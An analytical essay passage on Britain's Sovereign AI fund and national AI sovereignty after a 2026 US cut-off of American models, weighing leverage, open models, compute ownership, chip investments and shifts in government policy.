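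The cheapest protection is a model that a country can download and keep. A September newsletter from Fortune (2026) suggested that sovereignty might be "less about control and more about choice", since countries can combine chips, computing power and models from different places and adapt the result to local needs. It gave the example of Votee, a company that trained its model for about $250,000. Many of the strongest free models are Chinese. Britain would have to check them for security, and they may not match the best American models, but the Chinese government could not switch off a copy running in Britain.

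How much protection that gives depends on the task. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* distinguishes uses that need only "good enough" AI from those that need the most advanced models. A downloaded model could summarise a patient's notes. Defending a bank is harder, because the attackers may have a better model. Wise's standard therefore works for much of the economy if at least one supplier's model is held as a stored copy, but it fails for uses that need the most advanced models.

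### Leverage

Wise also argues that Britain can make itself too useful to cut off, a view the hosts summarise as sovereignty through leverage. He joked that if Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is coming to Britain to have a cough treated, he "is not going to turn the chips off". The joke depends on Wise's hope that Britain will lead the world in AI medicine, so that other countries would lose something valuable if they broke off relations.

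Others close to the fund take a similar view. Joséphine Kant, its head of ventures, told the FII Institute that she wanted to move from "sovereignty as control" to sovereignty "as leverage". According to Hazell, Narayan said at London Tech Week in June that Britain needed enough leverage to make its own choices about the technologies that matter, not ownership of every layer.

But Huang would not make the decision. In June, the Commerce Department gave the order, and Anthropic complied although it disagreed. Being useful to an American company helps only if the company can persuade its government, or if the government fears the consequences. If the trade publication Developing Telecoms is right, Britain's leverage failed the first time the country needed it. Its *Strategies for sovereignty in the Age of AI* reports that the United States consulted no allies beforehand and rejected a British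 request for an exemption at the G7 summit.

According to Anglofuturism, in *Jilly Cooper's Rivals, Cosine's sovereign AI, and Shabana Mahmood's spaceport gambit*, the ban also locked out the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models for dangers, even though it had worked closely with American labs and built an international reputation. One of the hosts who had interviewed Wise concluded that "if it's not your national model, you are going to be a vassal".

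Medicine also makes a poor threat, because Washington knows that Britain would hardly refuse to treat American patients or withhold a cancer drug over access to a coding model. A threat to withhold chip-making equipment would be more believable, but Britain has no equivalent of ASML's monopoly, and even the Netherlands has mostly used that monopoly to block sales to China under American pressure. Arm might give Britain some leverage, but its majority owner is Japanese.

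The way the affair ended gives Wise's argument some support. American AI companies earn a great deal from foreign customers, and Washington restored Fable 5 within three weeks, which suggests that a long ban on an ordinary commercial model would be costly for the United States. The continuing limits on Mythos 5 suggest that officials give less weight to that cost when they think a model is dangerous.

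### Owning a frontier model

The threat of a cut-off leads the policy writer Anton Leicht to a conclusion that Wise resists. Leicht had been sceptical about countries outside the United States and China building frontier AI, and in *The Moonshot* he still mocks Europeans who pretend they can do it in "a coworking space in Stockholm". But he argues that if events continue on their present course, sovereign frontier development "might yet become the only play". A country with its own frontier system would not need Washington's permission to use it, whereas suppliers and leverage can only make a refusal less likely or less harmful.

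Leicht puts the project's cost at about $500 billion over four years, shared among allied democracies, according to Reed, who interviewed him on 19 June during the cut-off. That is roughly 740 times the size of Wise's fund. The G7 countries other than the United States could afford it, but their treasuries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no business case, and Washington could press them to stop. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

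Leicht's alternative is for countries to specialise in whatever will remain scarce if intelligence becomes abundant. This is close to Wise's plan for medicine, but Leicht is gloomier. He thinks the United States would still have more leverage, and a reason to rebuild its own industries and cut its partners out.

Other critics think the whole idea of sovereign AI is mistaken. PoliticsHome's *Sovereign AI is a distraction* argues that no nation can create cutting-edge AI in isolation, and that pursuing sovereign AI could weaken Britain's technology. It describes a conference in Saudi Arabia where executives from all over the world were selling "sovereign" AI to foreign countries. Wise agrees that no country can do this in isolation. The objection works against a completely British stack, but it does not show that it makes no difference whether a country has one foreign supplier or five.

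Two articles from the investor Nathan Benaich show how much the June ban changed the argument. In Fortune (2025), a year before the ban, he warned that sovereignty at the top of the stack could become "a costly illusion" and told countries to invest in infrastructure instead of symbolic ownership. A week after the ban was ordered, his firm's Air Street Press published *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, which compares everyone outside the United States and China to a tenant whose landlord can cut them off. The two articles are compatible, since Benaich was already worried about dependence on foreign suppliers in 2025. But the danger he stressed changed from wasting money on a national model to having no alternative to a rented one.

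By October, British institutions were using similar language. George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, said Britain needed its own AI because foreign systems could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). The government's Council for Science and Technology warned that the country could become merely "a high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

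Lawfare proposes a compromise in which Europe keeps the ability to build a frontier model without necessarily building one. It cites an estimate that a full European stack would take $300 billion and ten years, which it considers unaffordable. For Britain, the compromise would mean keeping enough researchers and computing power to start a serious project if access failed. This fits Wise's definition better than relying on four American suppliers, but a country that began only after a cut-off might wait years for its model.

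### A pause, and the danger of AI

Wise's supply-chain argument also weakens his objection to a pause. If advanced chips depend on one Dutch company's machines, and two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power, a few governments could restrict AI development for everyone. The concentration that makes self-sufficiency hard would make a pause easier to enforce, so calling a pause "technologically untenable" is too strong. The main obstacle is political, since the United States and China would have to agree, and each would need to trust that the other was not training models in secret. Wise may well be right that they won't reach such an agreement.

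Wise does worry about how slowly government departments are taking up AI. He told the Anglofuturism hosts that Whitehall needed to move faster and that most people in government were "freaking out" less than he was. He also complained that the people who build AI models are too "obsessed with the dystopian" and, in the hosts' paraphrase, catastrophically bad at describing a good future.

Wise has a point about public persuasion, since people who hear mainly about disasters have little reason to want AI in their hospitals. But AI developers have a strong commercial interest in sounding cheerful and know more than most people about what their models can do, so their warnings deserve some attention. Fear of what models can do led to the June ban. A British strategy that treats dangerous capabilities as a messaging problem will be badly prepared the next time Washington takes them seriously.

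The hosts also asked Wise what would happen if AI automated all mental and manual work. They report that he called this an extremist argument. He said that tractors had once replaced the work of fifty men and that calculators were already better than people at arithmetic. He added that countries that handled such changes well had become richer than any before them.

The tractor is a poor precedent for full automation because it could only do farm work. The men it replaced found jobs in factories and offices, where employers still needed people. Under full automation, machines could by definition do those new jobs too, and more cheaply. Working horses are a less reassuring comparison, because they found no new occupation after the tractor arrived. History supports Wise if AI remains unable to do some valuable work, but his examples assume this, and he needs to argue for it.

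Wise also doesn't need to dismiss this possibility to defend his fund. If wages became a much smaller part of the economy, people would depend more on income from what they or their government owned. The economic level of sovereignty he describes would then matter more, and the fund's £500 million would look even smaller.

### National security

Ministers have made national security central to the case for the fund. At the launch in April, Liz Kendall said AI was "beyond negotiable for our national security", Tech.eu reported. The government said in its press release that the fund would reduce reliance on "a small number of foreign tech giants" for AI critical to prosperity and security.

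Wise himself has said much less about it. In the same press release, he said that AI "could be transformational for both our wealth and security", then moved on to talent, capital and founders. At the launch he described a mandate to back companies "we believe are national priorities and on commercial terms". His worry about someone turning off the chips is also a security concern, but he talked about it in terms of keeping things running and didn't discuss defence or intelligence.

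The difference could affect which companies get investment. Wise said at the launch that a company must have "the potential to be a huge commercial success". A start-up that made a tool for a few hundred intelligence analysts might fail that test, even if the country badly needed the tool. The Ministry of Defence could still buy it, but a fund that followed Wise's terms would have little reason to invest in the company.

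## How much compute Britain should own: June to December 2026

The fund can offer a start-up time on the AIRR's supercomputers as well as money. A single award can be as large as one million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so an award of that size would keep about 114 chips busy for a year. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,400 Nvidia chips, according to Hazell, and the whole machine would take 7.7 days to provide the same number of GPU hours.

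In April the fund gave six companies more than three million GPU hours in total. Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) puts the value of those hours at about £14 million, or roughly £4.70 an hour. At that rate, a full award is worth £4.7 million, about as much as the fund might pay for shares in a young company. Three million hours is about 23 days of Isambard-AI's full capacity, or 6% of its capacity for a year.

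A company that receives millions of pounds' worth of computing and gives up no shares has received something very like a grant, although Sovereign AI says this "is not a grant programme". In several cases the state got a right of first refusal in return. That right is worth more when investors are competing for the company, because it gets the taxpayer into a funding round that might otherwise have been closed. If the company struggles to find investors, the fund could have invested without it.

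The awards cost the Treasury little new money because the public had already paid for the machines. They do take computing time that academics would otherwise have used. Academics can probably spare 6% of a year's time on Isambard-AI, but a programme ten times larger would take more than half.

Two of the six recipients work in biology. Prima Mente is building models to understand diseases such as Alzheimer's, and Twig Bio wants to design organisms for industrial production. Odyssey builds models that simulate physical environments, Cursive works on AI agents that keep learning after release, and Cosine makes AI for defence and regulated industries that runs entirely inside the customer's own systems. The sixth, Doubleword, makes inference cheaper. Hazell, who works for the centre that operates Isambard-AI, reports that Doubleword runs models on it for 90–95% less than other leading providers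 charge. He doesn't say how much of the saving comes from Doubleword's software and how much from using a computer that taxpayers bought.

### Lumen

Cosine has the most ambitious plan of the six. In June it announced Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model, and said it would train the model on Isambard-AI. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven organisations, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, signed memoranda of understanding to help shape it. Three of the other signatories, Thales UK, Leonardo UK and Telefónica Tech, belong to French, Italian and Spanish groups. Cosine aimed to deliver the model in late 2026.

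Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* credits Lumen with £500 million of government funding. That appears to be a mistake, since £500 million is the whole fund's budget, and Hazell describes Cosine as one of several companies chosen under it. The support the fund has announced for Cosine is a share of the £14 million of computing time.

A million GPU hours is not much for a frontier model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million for the final training of its V3 model in 2024, and Meta used about 31 million for the largest version of Llama 3.1 the same year. Both models are now far behind the best. With a million hours, Cosine could train an existing open model further on code, but it could not build a leading model from scratch. The adapted model would not be at the frontier, but it would still meet Wise's test that it can't be switched off from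 abroad.

Thoughtworks makes a better point about reliability. A model that a British company trained and runs in Britain can still fail. A bank that replaced three American suppliers with Lumen alone would be better protected from the US government but more vulnerable to ordinary faults.

### The AI Hardware Plan

On 8 June, the day Cosine announced Lumen, Liz Kendall published the UK government's £1.1 billion *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). Most of the money, £750 million, is for a new AIRR supercomputer that will combine several kinds of chip. Hazell says it should start operating in 2030. (The government is spending a separate £750 million on a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.) The rest of the plan's money is £120 million for developing and testing new hardware, £80 million for training chip engineers, £18 million for hardware security, and up to £150 million from the British Business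 Bank for a venture fund run by the Californian firm Playground Global.

The supercomputer's budget includes £400 million for specialised chips. The first £150 million is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product once it meets a set standard, so that its makers can raise money to build it. Ministers had offered £100 million in November 2025. They now planned to award the £150 million in the summer of 2026, then spend the other £250 million on specialised hardware.

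The best-known commitment of this kind dates from 2009, when governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. They set out in advance what an acceptable vaccine had to do and how much they would pay for each dose. The Hardware Plan is much vaguer. It says the £150 million is for "novel, high-performance inference chips", and the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* says the sellers will be innovative start-ups and British firms already at the cutting edge of chip design. But the plan sets no requirements for the chips' speed, power use or price. Officials may set those in the contracts, but until they do, a start-up cannot show investors exactly what it must achieve to get paid.

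A published standard would also help with a conflict of interest. The fund buys shares in chip companies, and under the plan it is also meant to prepare their products for use in the AIRR. If the AIRR then buys those chips, the fund's shares in those companies go up. Officials could be tempted to buy a mediocre chip from a company the state partly owns, and a public test of performance would make that harder.

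### Backing chip companies

The fund's fifth equity investment was in OLIX, a London company founded in 2024 that designs inference chips. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), published on 3 August, says the money was part of a "nine-figure" round but does not give the fund's share. OLIX is designing a family of chips, each for a different part of the work a model does to produce an answer. It also designs the links between the chips and the software that coordinates them, which Sovereign AI (2026) calls unusual in AI hardware.

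Chip companies fit Wise's aim of making Britain hard to cut off. First, a British designer would give the country a supplier outside the American group that dominates the market. Second, if American labs depended on British chips, Washington would hurt its own companies by starting a dispute. Withholding chips would be a more believable threat than withholding medicine. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made the second argument in the OLIX announcement: "Countries that build chips will build leverage." The announcement did not quote Wise.

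Specialising in AI chips is also sensible for a small country. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry* had told ministers that Britain would probably never catch the leaders with a broad approach and should concentrate on the parts of the industry likely to grow fastest. It cited a forecast that the market for AI chips would grow about 30% a year until 2030.

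But Narayan's word "build" is too strong, because OLIX designs chips and the most advanced chip factories are mainly in Taiwan. Fractile, another British chip designer backed by the fund, planned to expand its team in Taiwan and the United States as well as in Britain, according to Verdict's *Fractile raises 220m funding*. The Hardware Plan accepts this dependence and promises British companies "reliable access to overseas facilities", not a British factory for the most advanced chips.

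American companies also supply most chip-design software, and US export rules can cover chips made abroad with American software or machinery. In 2025 the US government briefly restricted sales of this software to China. In a serious dispute, it could therefore prevent a British chip from being made.

The AIRR's existing machines depend even more on foreign suppliers. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips in a system built by the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Zenith in Cambridge, the network's newest machine, comes from Dell and AMD. Isambard-AI's central processors do use designs from Arm, which is based in Cambridge, but Nvidia developed the chips in California and had them made in Taiwan. An export ban would cut off spare parts for these machines, though they would keep running.

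In November the fund joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) says the round valued the company at over £5 billion and names CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, among the other investors. A £10 million investment would have bought at most 0.2% of Fractile, and a stake that small would do little to keep the company British if its chips succeed.

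### How much is enough

Wise does not appear to have said how much computing power the state should own, though others have been more specific. He does not appear to have called for a large programme of state data centres either. His fund hands out time on machines that ministers have already decided to buy.

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that Britain should not try to out-build the United States or China, because money is limited, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular. It proposes enough British-controlled capacity at home for "critical inference", which means running models that the country cannot do without. Any surplus would go to start-ups, universities and joint projects with other middle-sized powers.

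Chatham House gives no cost for emergency capacity, but Isambard-AI, which cost about £225 million, provides a rough guide. If each of its 5,400 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second, a realistic rate for a large, efficient open model, the machine could produce about 470 billion tokens a day. Two million civil servants and NHS staff could each use about 230,000 tokens a day, more than the length of a novel. By this measure, emergency capacity for summarising notes and answering questions is cheap. AI agents that write software or defend networks can use that many tokens very quickly, so the cost depends mostly on which uses count as critical.

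In *Is datacentre sovereignty really that important?*, the technology blogger Martin Alderson doubts that the location of data centres matters much. A request takes about 80 milliseconds to travel from Britain to the east coast of America and back, while a leading model takes 1.6 to 3.6 seconds to begin its answer. He also considers the economic benefits of hosting data centres small. He estimates that a 100-megawatt site in London pays about £6 million a year in business rates, and says it might employ only a few dozen people. He suggests that a gigawatt of data centres might bring in close to £100 million a year, although his London figure implies about £60 million.

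Alderson's main argument is that having a data centre in Britain does not give the government control over it. An American company that owns the computers in a Slough data centre uses them to serve customers all over the world, and the British government cannot make it put Britons first. Seizing the building would not help, because the owner could wipe the machines remotely and any captured model would soon be out of date. Alderson thinks the government should sign contracts for guaranteed computing power, wherever the machines are.

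This is a strong objection to counting private data centres as sovereign, and it applies to many of the billions announced for AI Growth Zones. It is much weaker against publicly owned machines such as Isambard-AI. His alternative also has a weakness. A contract protects Britain against a supplier that would rather sell to someone else, but an American company will obey an export order, as Anthropic did in June, whatever it has promised a British customer.

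One of the more expensive proposals came in September, when technology executives wrote to ministers asking for at least £20 billion over five years. The money would fund computing power, electricity, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industries. They argued that countries without these things risk depending on decisions made elsewhere. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) names Cosine, BT and HPE among the signatories, all of which could expect to win some of the work.

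The £20 billion is nearly twenty times the investment in the AIRR, which the Hardware Plan puts at just over £1 billion. Hazell reports that the cloud company Nebius will spend about £1.7 billion to bring its British capacity to 65 megawatts, or about £26 million per megawatt. At that price, £20 billion would buy about 760 megawatts, around 50% more than the government eventually hopes to have at Culham. The executives were also asking for power, networks and support for British models, so the money would buy less capacity than that. It would still be far more than critical inference seems to need, unless much of the economy counts as critical.

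The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, put less weight on hardware. It sent its advice to the AI minister in July, and the government published it on 19 October. According to EconoTimes, the council asked for a national plan with coordinated decisions, investment in skills, data and public trust, and "trusted access" to leading models. Only trusted access would have helped in June, and Britain cannot provide it alone, because the US government would have to promise access and keep that promise through the next security scare.

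In November the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, set out a roadmap for a British open-weight model, which anybody could download and run. Britain would know how such a model had been trained, which is harder to establish for a Chinese one. A year earlier, ai@cam had recommended connecting open-source models with public computing power and with institutions that would use them.

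Britain could afford the computing for a modest model. At the fund's rate of £4.70 an hour, DeepSeek's 2.8 million GPU hours would cost about £13 million and occupy Isambard-AI for three weeks. Meta's 31 million GPU hours would cost about £145 million and take eight months. These costs exclude salaries, data and failed experiments. Matching the best models of 2026 would cost far more. Britain would have to pay again for each new version.

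A cheaper model would still not give Britain full sovereignty. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, another signatory of the September letter, said in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* that businesses can gain considerable independence from open models and British hosting. But if the most capable models remain abroad, he said, they have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". For most hospitals and councils, operational sovereignty would be a great improvement.

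### Customers or capital

Several of these proposals rest on the idea that British AI companies lack customers more than they lack investors. The Hardware Plan argues that without early buyers, many chip companies will struggle to get past the prototype stage, especially against established foreign suppliers. The September letter asked for guaranteed public purchases and a fast-track route for urgent national projects.

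The chip companies' fundraising supports this view. Fractile raised £165 million in May and more than £500 million in November, so it was hardly short of capital. A large order from the AIRR would give it proof that its chips work in a real machine, which investors cannot provide. Cosine is in a similar position because it has eleven well-known partners, but a memorandum of understanding doesn't usually commit a partner to buy anything.

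More customers would also ease Wise's worry about foreign ownership, since a company with revenue needs to sell fewer shares. But public orders cannot replace British investors in a company that needs £500 million. Tristan Shortland of the IT company Infinity Group also told SC Media UK that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability". If public bodies have to buy British products that are worse than the American ones, patients and taxpayers will be worse off.

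Wise's fund already offers contracts alongside its investments, but the £400 million for chips is four times the size of that contract scheme and belongs to the supercomputer programme. On this argument, the people who write the AIRR's contracts may do more for British chip companies than the fund does.

### The change of government

Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister on 22 June, and Andy Burnham succeeded him in July. On 20 July Burnham broke up DSIT, the department that had created the fund, and gave Narayan a Cabinet seat as AI minister. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reports that DSIT's work went to a new business and science department, the culture department, and a new office serving the prime minister and Cabinet. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce chaired by Patrick Vallance, the former science minister, who reports directly to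 him, according to Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*.

The fund survived and kept investing. The Cabinet Office published both the OLIX and Fractile announcements, which suggests that the fund is now closer to the prime minister. In October the chancellor, John Healey, gave it another £60 million, an increase of about 12%. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the same package contained £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £165 million for biosecurity. The new government therefore put more of its extra money into protection against AI's dangers than into shares.

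It is unclear whether Wise is still chair. The OECD policy database entry *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) named him as chair on 28 July, but it also placed the unit in DSIT, which Burnham had abolished eight days earlier. The OLIX and Fractile announcements both quoted Joséphine Kant on the fund's behalf. Wise appears to have made no public statement about the fund since August. His one-year appointment was due to end on 21 November 2026, and the government does not seem to have announced an extension or a successor.
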